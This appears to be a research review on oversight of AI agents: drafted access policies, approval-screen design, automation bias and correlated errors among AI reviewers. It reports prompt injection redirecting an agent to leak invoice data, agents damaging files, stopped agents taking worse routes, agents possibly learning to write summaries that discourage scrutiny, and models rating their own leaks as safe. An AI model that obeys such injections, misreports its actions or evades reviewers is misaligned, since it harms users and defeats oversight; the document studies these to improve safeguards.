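Three people independently labeled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0% of those 100 tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, so many of the mismatches involved only a secondary action, such as when a tool edits a document and also notifies other people. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary collection.

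Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure lowered the share it missed to 11% but raised the share it wrongly stopped to 7%. Asking didn't help more because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Its confidence fell below the threshold for asking on only 3 of the 120 tools.

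The labels for difficult tools weren't stable either. Yan had the model label ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. Five of the difficult tools received different action labels in different runs, while the labels for the clear ones never changed. So a "never delete" rule could cover a tool or miss it, depending on which run produced the tool's label. Yan's system saves each label after the first run, which keeps the rule consistent but also preserves any mistake.

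The email rule also has to check the address in each call, because even a perfect label only describes what a tool can do in general. `send_email` has the same label whether the message goes to a colleague or a competitor. Yan concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### A commercial version

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a service that lets customers describe access rules in plain English and uses an AI model to translate them into Cedar, AWS's formal policy language. The service became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In AWS's example, the rule lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. Software between the agent and its tools then checks every request against the policy.

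Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. Denying by default would close part of the gap in the email rule. If no rule lets the agent set up automatic forwarding, it can't, even if nobody thought about forwarding. But if a rule meant to let the agent share documents with colleagues doesn't restrict the recipients, the agent could also share them with outsiders.

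The service first checks that each drafted rule refers to tools and fields that exist. Then, according to AWS, it translates the rule into a mathematical formula to check whether the rule allows everything, denies everything or contains conditions that can never be true. It uses the errors it finds to correct the draft.

Neither stage would detect that an email rule had left out `cc`, because the rule refers to a real tool and a real field and neither allows nor denies everything. Both stages look for general signs of a bad rule and, unlike ActGov's check, don't compare the draft with an invariant the company has stated. AWS tells customers to verify that the generated policies match their requirements, and warns that "precision is essential for security."

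The strict check is the default, but a customer can tell AWS to ignore its findings, which leaves only the first stage. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* documentation, the service deletes drafts after seven days, so customers need to review them and create any policies before then. By default, a new policy takes effect as soon as the customer creates it. AWS also offers a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without blocking anything.

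A policy can also sort actions by how much supervision they need. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run, telling an operator about medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. The company in the example might prefer this to a complete ban on outside email. The agent could write to colleagues freely, and a person would approve messages to customers.

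### Consistent rules can still be wrong

Formal rules and code give consistent decisions, but *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact produces the same wrong decision every time.

Information about tools is often incomplete. One of ToolGuardian's methods is to run each tool in a controlled environment and record what it does. If a tool sends data to its maker only when it receives an unusually large file, and no test run includes one, the system won't record that behavior.

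Rules can also fail when they are applied to each action separately. In one of ToolGuardian's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both tools are harmless and each action is acceptable on its own, but together they could move confidential records to an outside service without triggering the email rule.

Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on 20 scenarios, eight of which combined several actions. The complete rules got all 20 right. A version without the rules about combinations still handled each individual action correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight combinations. The perfect score mostly shows that the rules work as intended, because the researchers designed the rules and the scenarios together.

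AWS has since extended its drafting tool to some rules of this kind. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules about the order of actions, how often an agent may perform them, and their cumulative effect. A company could use such a rule to stop an agent from contacting outside services after it has read customer records. As with forwarding, someone has to realize that the combination is dangerous before asking for the rule.

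### Rules that are too broad

A drafting system can also learn from a user's decisions, but a single approval is compatible with many rules. Suppose the user lets the agent email a tax return to the company's accountant. The system could propose any of these:

- The agent may send this document to this accountant once.
- The agent may send tax documents to this accountant.
- The agent may send anything to anyone at the accountant's firm.
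- The agent may send attachments outside the company.

All four fit the approval, and the broader ones save the user more prompts. A system that tries to reduce interruptions will therefore tend to favor the broader ones. Yan cites Janus, a research system that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one.

Yan suggests that the system wait until the user has made several similar decisions, then propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. If the user keeps approving messages to one person, for example, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. This is safer, but repeated approvals are good evidence only if the user read the requests. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a system that learned from those inattentive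 approvals would have permanently allowed similar commands.

### Rules learned from incomplete records

Records of normal work can also leave out legitimate activity, which can make the drafted policy too strict. If the company drafts its email rule from records that run from March to November, the records may contain no messages to the auditors who arrive in January, and so nothing that would lead the model to include an exception for the auditors.

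In Zhang and colleagues' tests of ActGov, the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks under a policy built for a different benchmark. On AgentDyn, it completed 10.0% of tasks under a policy built from AgentDojo, compared with 60.0% under the policy built for AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, it completed 22.4% under the AgentDyn policy, compared with 75.5% under the AgentDojo policy. No attacks succeeded under either mismatched policy, mainly because the agent could do very little.

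The published rules help explain this. Only eight of the 19 rules in the catalog were active in both policies. One of the rules used only for AgentDyn stops the agent from checking a bank balance before it pays a bill, unless the task calls for that check. The rule may have blocked an attack in the simulation, but many people would want an assistant to make sure they had enough money.

More records of the same kind may not help much. In the tests without human review, halving the training material reduced completed tasks only from 53.3% to 50.0%. Moving to unfamiliar tasks hurt performance far more, so a company should probably focus more on which kinds of work its records leave out than on how many records it has.

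### Rules that are out of date

A rule can also be right when the company adopts it and become wrong later. The company might buy another firm whose staff use different addresses, or its email provider might add a button that shares a whole conversation through a public link. An earlier proof applies only to the facts it covered, which didn't include the new button.

Few of these systems automatically deal with policies going out of date. ActGov freezes its policy once the administrator has confirmed it. In AWS's service, drafts expire after a week but adopted policies never do. Kholkar and Ahuja plan to regenerate policies whenever the underlying documents, code or data formats change significantly, and to test each new version against earlier results. They haven't built this yet, and regeneration would need to preserve the corrections that engineers made by hand.

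In the meantime, companies will mostly hear about outdated rules that block too much, because employees will complain if the agent refuses to email their new colleagues. But if a company sells a division and leaves its addresses on the internal list, the agent can keep emailing people who now work for someone else, and nobody has much reason to complain.

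## How recommendations are shown to the person who approves them

A programmer asks an agent to get a project's tests running, and the agent asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command runs the file `setup.py` but doesn't show what is in it. The file might install a few packages or send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. An AI reviewer's recommendation to allow the command adds little if the programmer can't tell what the reviewer checked. Drafted rules have the same problem. The rule `deny if action = send_email and to_outside` looks complete, but the person approving it might not notice that it misses outside recipients in the `cc` field.

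### What a person needs to know

A prompt that prints only the command covers part of the first row of this table. The right-hand column is an invented example of a prompt that covers all six rows.

| What the programmer needs | What a fuller prompt could show |
|---|---|
| The exact action | `python3 setup.py`, its folder, and the version of the file that will run |
| Its effect | Adds 14 files to the project and a line to `~/.bashrc`, a script that runs whenever a shell starts |
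| Whether it can be undone | The file changes can, but anything sent over the network can't |
| What the user asked for | "Get the tests running" |
| The rule that applies | Changes outside the project need a person's approval |
| What the AI reviewer couldn't check | What the script does once it has network access |

With the fuller prompt, the programmer doesn't have to read any Python to wonder why running tests requires a change to `~/.bashrc`.

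The last row matters most when the prompt includes a recommendation. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it may be unable to distinguish an agent that looked up the job it is trying to cancel from one that guessed. Someone who sees only the word "allow" could reasonably assume that the classifier had checked.

The answers an approver can give also matter. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agent products involve their users, the coding agent Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let people attach comments or changes at some review points. With that option, the programmer could write "run it, but leave `~/.bashrc` alone". If they could only answer "allow" or "deny", they would have to either accept an unwanted change or go without the tests.

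### Damage that people had approved

The `setup.py` example comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused their file access. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. A few reports involved both. For users who had let actions run without prompts, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had persuaded them to keep prompts on.

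Approval prompts can also make harmless actions hard to understand. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. Codex asked to run a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` edits files in place, choosing that answer could have let Codex edit other files later without asking.

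The reports also show why a prompt should state whether an action can be undone. Of the incidents and attacks whose outcomes Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% caused at least some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware.

People rarely file a report when an approval goes well, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm. An AI agent also did most of the labeling, although the researchers labeled the first 100 reports themselves and reviewed the agent's output.

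Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. When the agent finishes, the user gets a list of the files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit or discard the changes. For example, if `setup.py` altered `~/.bashrc`, the user would find out before the real file changed. But YoloFS prompts the user before the agent accesses secrets, because reading a password can't be undone.

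In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review, but the user would have to spot them in the list.

### Three designs compared

Giving approvers better information doesn't determine when to ask them at all. Yan's study of 113 people compared three approaches. One group approved every action by hand, another wrote four standing rules first, and in the third an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The user's requests called for 11 of the day's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

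| | Every action approved by hand | AI screens first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of actions, Yan estimates that the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action by hand (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the group with rules and the group with AI screening was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the requested actions, so the stricter groups weren't refusing everything.

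Most of the overreaching actions that ran did so because participants approved them when asked. "Allow" rules let 15 run, and "never" rules stopped 31. The other 199 went to the participants for a decision because the participants had chosen "ask", and they approved 133.

That approval rate could be high partly because participants saw different prompts. A participant who chose "never" for private data never got the request to read private messages, so the people who did get it may have been more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every action that a rule settled is counted as a refusal, the group with rules still approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

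Some participants may also have disagreed with Yan about what counts as overreach. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. The group with rules also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages (74%), compared with 35% and 43% in the other groups.

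For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", which looks like the cautious option between "allow" and "never". Yan hadn't preselected any option, and "never" wouldn't have interfered with the day's tasks, since they didn't require private data. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had said minutes earlier, before the task, should "never" happen. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the study can't show whether they did.

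The AI screening saved time by approving eight of the 11 requested actions itself, but it didn't appear to help participants refuse overreaching ones. The model sent participants the other three requested actions and all seven overreaching ones, so every block was a person's decision. Seven of the ten prompts therefore deserved a refusal, and participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw every action, though a difference that small could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that people check more carefully whenever a larger share of the requests is bad.

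Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs. A company that tested these approval screens only by asking users whether they felt in control would have missed the 20-point difference in what users blocked.

The study is limited because it simulated one day with no real money or private data at stake. Its three designs also differ in more than one respect, so it can't isolate what caused the gap. Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among the 94 participants originally assigned at random, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the late recruits don't account for the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

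### When every step is permitted

Yan's participants could recognize overreach from the action itself, but that isn't always possible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains a prompt injection, and the agent obeys it by filling `report.csv` with raw invoice rows instead of totals. The agent then requests approval to send the auditor that file. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Even an approval prompt that showed the exact command would not reveal that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

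Their proposed screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

1. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient as trusted software recorded them, without relying on the agent's description. If any of these change after approval, the software checks again.
3. It combines the pending action with its history in one statement. For the invoices, this says that the attachment was built from raw rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.
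4. It links each claim to the recorded events behind it and marks any gaps in the record.

To produce the statement, the software tracks where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it:

*history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input k)*

This is deliberately cautious. A legitimate file of totals is also made from raw rows, so the software must consider how the agent made the file as well as what it read. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. The screen doesn't show this verdict, so the person has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

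Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
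| With the user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two rows are the best test of the ledger's format because both interfaces contain the same facts. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favor, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger may well help, but the study is too small to show it. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people the facts in either format.

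The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on links across several steps, which is where it should have been most useful. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file's contents passed through several other files before being sent out.

Fuller screens also lead reviewers to refuse more legitimate requests and spend longer reading, which is easy to overlook when half the requests are unsafe. Suppose a company has 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and its reviewers behave like these volunteers. With the short description, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three and refuse about 140. The company would stop roughly three more unsafe actions, but its reviewers would refuse 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly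 five more hours reading. That would be worthwhile for payments but not for temporary files. Real reviewers would probably become less suspicious once they learned how rare unsafe requests were.

In the study with volunteers, the statements of consequence were always correct, and nobody has tested whether people notice when one is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested separately how well the software finds violations. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it recognized 69 with complete records but only 51 with incomplete ones. The researchers acknowledge that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead the person it was meant to help.

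### Approving a plan instead of a command

If single actions are hard to judge, having people approve the whole plan in advance might work better. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

But the gap doesn't show that reviewing plans is safer, because neither percentage measures how many dangerous proposals users caught. Users often reject plans over matters of taste. A user might reject three plans to get a different database, then approve a fourth that deletes customer records.

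An agent also writes its plan before it has read everything. In the invoice case, the plan would have been "send the auditor summary totals", and the user would have been right to approve it, because the prompt injection came later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan is a good way to settle what the user wants, but someone or something still has to compare the agent's later actions with the plan.

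### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, distinguishes two resulting errors. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, a programmer might not read a command because the AI reviewer didn't flag it. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as approving a leak because the reviewer recommended "allow".

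One possible remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 participants, who read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first.

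| | AI's assessment first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Advice evidently pulled people towards the right answer when it was correct and away from it when it was wrong. But the third row shows that the remedy, having people write down their own view first, didn't do much to protect that view. Only 43.2% of the people who had judged first gave the correct answer after seeing the wrong assessment, and the difference from the other group was small enough to be chance.

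However, only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Many others moved to "medium probability of guilt", which matched neither the AI's assessment nor what the witnesses suggested. An approval screen has no middle option, so it's hard to say what those people would do if they had to choose between "allow" and "deny".

Other experiments more clearly favor having people judge before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then revised their own. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing a lower-carbohydrate meal followed wrong advice less often if they had answered first. A company could also keep the first judgment and send any disagreement with the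 AI reviewer to a second person, so that the first person can't hide the disagreement by changing their answer.

How much people defer also depends on how reliable the system has been. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As an AI reviewer's recommendations improve, people may therefore become less likely to notice a bad one.

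Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less of this bias than 702 demographically similar members of the public. The researchers suggest military education and experience with AI may be the reason, but they can't rule out other differences between cadets and civilians.

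Stakes and expertise probably affect automation bias too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. A programmer deciding about their own files is closer to the experts, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. But the programmer is also trying to get something else done, and may check recommendations less carefully as a result.

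Giving people the final say can increase their trust in an algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendation if they could adjust it, and they felt more confident in the result. They also followed recommendations from an algorithm more closely than almost identical ones from a person.

None of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues did, but they deliberately left out any recommendation. The size of automation bias in agent approval is therefore unknown. A direct test would give people the same requests with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none, and vary how often the recommendations are wrong.

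### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Approval fatigue sets in over a session, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also get worse at overseeing agents over months or years, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over the work, people get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on. They then have to step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, when they most need the skills they have stopped using. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

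If a company trains its agents using each approval as a sign of success, tired reviewers may reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agents could then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage questions, which would make the reviewers even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that although people learned how far to trust search engines, this does not show that they will adapt to agents. They note that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a result, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize an action in the middle of a long task. They consider better tools necessary but not enough, since explanations can be wrong and people seldom read them closely.

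The loss of skill is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from aviation, medicine, writing with chatbots and developers' own accounts. Confirming it would require a study that followed the same people over a long period as they approved agent actions. The training loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

The paper's proposals don't depend on its whole argument being right. They include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the recommendation, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Another proposal is to plant known errors among the requests. This seems the most useful, because it measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, which approval rates can't show. However, it also adds requests to the queue and lets an employer monitor individual employees, a risk the paper acknowledges.

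### Buttons, scores and batches

If "Allow" is preselected, the approver can accept it by pressing Enter, but refusing takes several keystrokes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Preselecting "Allow" would therefore probably lead to more missed dangers, and preselecting "Block" to more wrong blocks. For actions that are hard to undo, the interface should preselect neither.

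Confidence scores are easy to misread. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer that always recommends "allow" is right 99% of the time and catches nothing, so "99% confident" may only mean that danger is rare. Confidence in "allow" is informative if it is reliably lower for dangerous requests than for harmless ones, which a company has to check against past cases. Yan's tool-labeling model was often confident when it was wrong. A note such as "couldn't check whose job this is" would probably help the approver more than a score, since it gives them something to look up.

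Batch approval has more advantages. Zhong et al. and Mitchell et al. both favor letting an agent finish a unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together. Reviewers are interrupted less often and see related steps side by side, which could help in cases like the invoices. But if 40 changes share one "Approve all" button, refusing a single bad one takes extra work, and the labeling experiment suggests that many people won't do it. The screen should therefore show the most serious changes first and let people reject changes individually. Emails and payments that the agent has already sent don't belong in such a batch.

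### Changes to drafted rules

The screen for approving a drafted rule needs the most careful design, because one approval can decide thousands of later actions. The administrator needs to see the rule's effects as well as its wording. For an email rule, the screen could show the old and new versions, then list past emails that the new version would treat differently. If the change would have blocked 212 of last month's messages and released three that the old rule had stopped, the administrator should review those three first.

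The screen also needs invented messages, such as an email with an outside address only in `cc`, because past messages can't reveal a gap that nobody has run into yet. The administrator could say what should happen to each one before seeing what the draft policy would do. Judging first would be slow if done for every command, but it is practical for a rule that someone adopts once. Any difference between the administrator's answer and the draft's result points to a mistake in the draft or in the administrator's thinking, which is worth finding before the rule takes effect. The answers could also become invariants for a system like ActGov to check.

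Yan similarly suggests showing ordinary users some of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them, along with an estimate of how often this would happen. The study's participants had no such preview, so it is still unknown whether one would have led them to choose "never" more often.

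## What can go wrong when the AI reviewer enforces its own decisions

A bad recommendation does no damage until a person accepts it. Under automated enforcement, a wrong decision takes effect immediately, whether it allows a command that should have been blocked or blocks one that should have been allowed. The same reviewer also works in thousands of sessions, so it can make the same mistake in all of them, and people may not notice because no one has to approve its decisions.

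The table sorts the risks by how good the evidence is. "Observed" means the problem has happened in a real system, "tested" means it appeared in an experiment, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning that nobody has yet checked.

| What can go wrong | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI reviewers miss the same danger | Tested | Labeled agent actions, exam questions |
| A model underrates the risk of its own actions | Tested | Coding and computer-use tasks |
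| One wrong block stops work everywhere | Observed in antivirus software, argued for AI reviewers | A faulty update in 2010 |
| A stopped agent tries a worse route | Observed | Anthropic's incident log |
| Missed dangers leave no record | Observed | OpenAI's later searches of its agents' activity |
| Past approvals turn into looser rules | Argued | How records and complaints accumulate |
| People lose practice | Argued | Studies from other fields |
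| A reviewer weakens its own policy | Argued | Loss of a separate check |
| Someone misleads the reviewer | Tested | OpenAI's red-teaming |
| A model hides its intent from the reviewer | Argued | What the reviewer can and can't examine |

### The same error in a thousand sessions

Suppose 1,000 agents request the same harmful action, and each agent's reviewer has a 10% chance of missing it. If the reviewers err independently, about 100 requests get through. If the reviewers all make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get through and a 90% chance that none do.

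| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number let through | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 300 |
| Chance that none gets through | Practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that all 1,000 get through | Practically zero | 10% |

The average is the same, so a company that only knows its reviewer's miss rate can't tell which column it is in. The spread depends on how strongly the errors of any two reviewers correlate:

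*standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))*

Here *n* is the number of requests, *p* is the miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between errors, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are completely shared. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a median correlation of 0.43 between the misses of different AI models, counting an escalation to a person as a miss. At that correlation the standard deviation is 197, much closer to its value for completely shared errors than for independent ones.

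Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on the action. They can be worse when each agent would delete a different customer's database, because a company might manage to restore 100 databases from backups but not 1,000. But if every agent is about to publish the same password, one leak does all the damage. Independent errors then make a leak almost certain, while a shared error leaves a 90% chance of no leak.

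Copies of one reviewer won't always agree, because a language model's answers can vary between runs and the agents' conversations will differ. But a company can change all the copies at once by updating the model. Yang tested two versions of Claude Sonnet on the same cases. Sonnet 4.6 missed 3.8% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 20% of the harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 17% and wrongly blocked 1%. Claude Code's classifier has moved between the same two models, but these rates don't apply to it because it uses its own instructions. Instructions seem to matter a lot. In an older set of results labeled Sonnet 4.6, collected with differently worded instructions, the model wrongly blocked under 2% of harmless actions.

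The company may not know the model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases and got Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the technical record naming the model that had answered.

### Why a second AI reviewer adds less than expected

A second reviewer can catch some of the actions that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of the actions that should be blocked and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them, but if they make the same errors, both will still miss 10%.

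Yang tested this on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The reviewers were several AI models and a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

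Adding the second Claude model halved the misses, but it would have cut them by nine tenths if its errors had been independent of the first model's. The fixed rules were slightly less accurate than the second model but worked much better when paired with the first.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent reviewers that would do as well as the real combination:

*equivalent reviewers = ln(share that all of them miss) ÷ ln(their average miss rate)*

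The average is a geometric mean, which for two reviewers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two Claude models together were worth about 1.3 reviewers, which is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105). When an escalation counted as a miss, even four AI models together were worth only 1.65 reviewers, while the fixed rules combined with one AI model were worth between 1.9 and 2.1.

Pairing models from different vendors helped little. Pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 reviewers, and pairs that included an OpenAI model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. Pairs that included a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for which Yang had better records, were worth only 1.26 to 1.34.

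It isn't clear why the models fail together. Some actions may be hard for any model, in which case using a reviewer from a different company won't help. Yang's estimates of the share explained by difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, and the data aren't sufficient to determine what explains the rest.

The results also don't mean that a few text patterns will make an AI reviewer safe. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions on cloud and infrastructure tasks, which they weren't written for. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by a fifth. But alongside three AI models, the new rules caught nothing extra, because the models already caught those actions. The test also didn't include an attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

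Models also share mistakes on ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

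*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better reviewers may therefore miss fewer dangers but be more likely to miss the same ones.

Taking a vote among several AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. A company could instead block an action whenever any reviewer objects. This would catch more dangerous actions, but it would also block every safe action that even one reviewer wrongly objected to.

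These exam results are only indirect evidence about agents. When the only answers are "allow" and "block", two reviewers that are both wrong about an action always give the same answer. Only Yang measured the important thing, which is whether reviewers are wrong about the same actions.

### When the reviewer and the agent use the same model

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of dangerous actions and, when it works as an agent, avoids every one it recognizes. The dangerous actions it still proposes all come from the 10% it doesn't recognize. A reviewer built on the same model, with the same information, would miss nearly all of them. Yet it would score 90% on a test that used dangerous actions from other sources.

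Real agents don't always behave like the one in this example. An overeager agent may recognize that a force push is risky and propose it anyway to finish the job, and a reviewer that only has to judge the risk could well stop it. But the example shows why a reviewer's score on a standard test can overstate how well it will do with the agent it supervises. This applies to a Claude Code user who chooses Sonnet 5 as the agent, because the default classifier also runs on Sonnet 5.

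Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of a related problem in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or in the same conversation where the model had just produced it. Models rated their own actions as safer and more correct in the second case, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection.

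In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 out of 10 after committing the leak itself. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The bias also made the ratings worse at separating good code from bad. In a new conversation, the model rated working code above broken code in about 99% of comparisons. When it rated code it had just written, that share fell to between 89% and 92%. The drop mostly didn't occur with code from another model, so a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could easily miss it.

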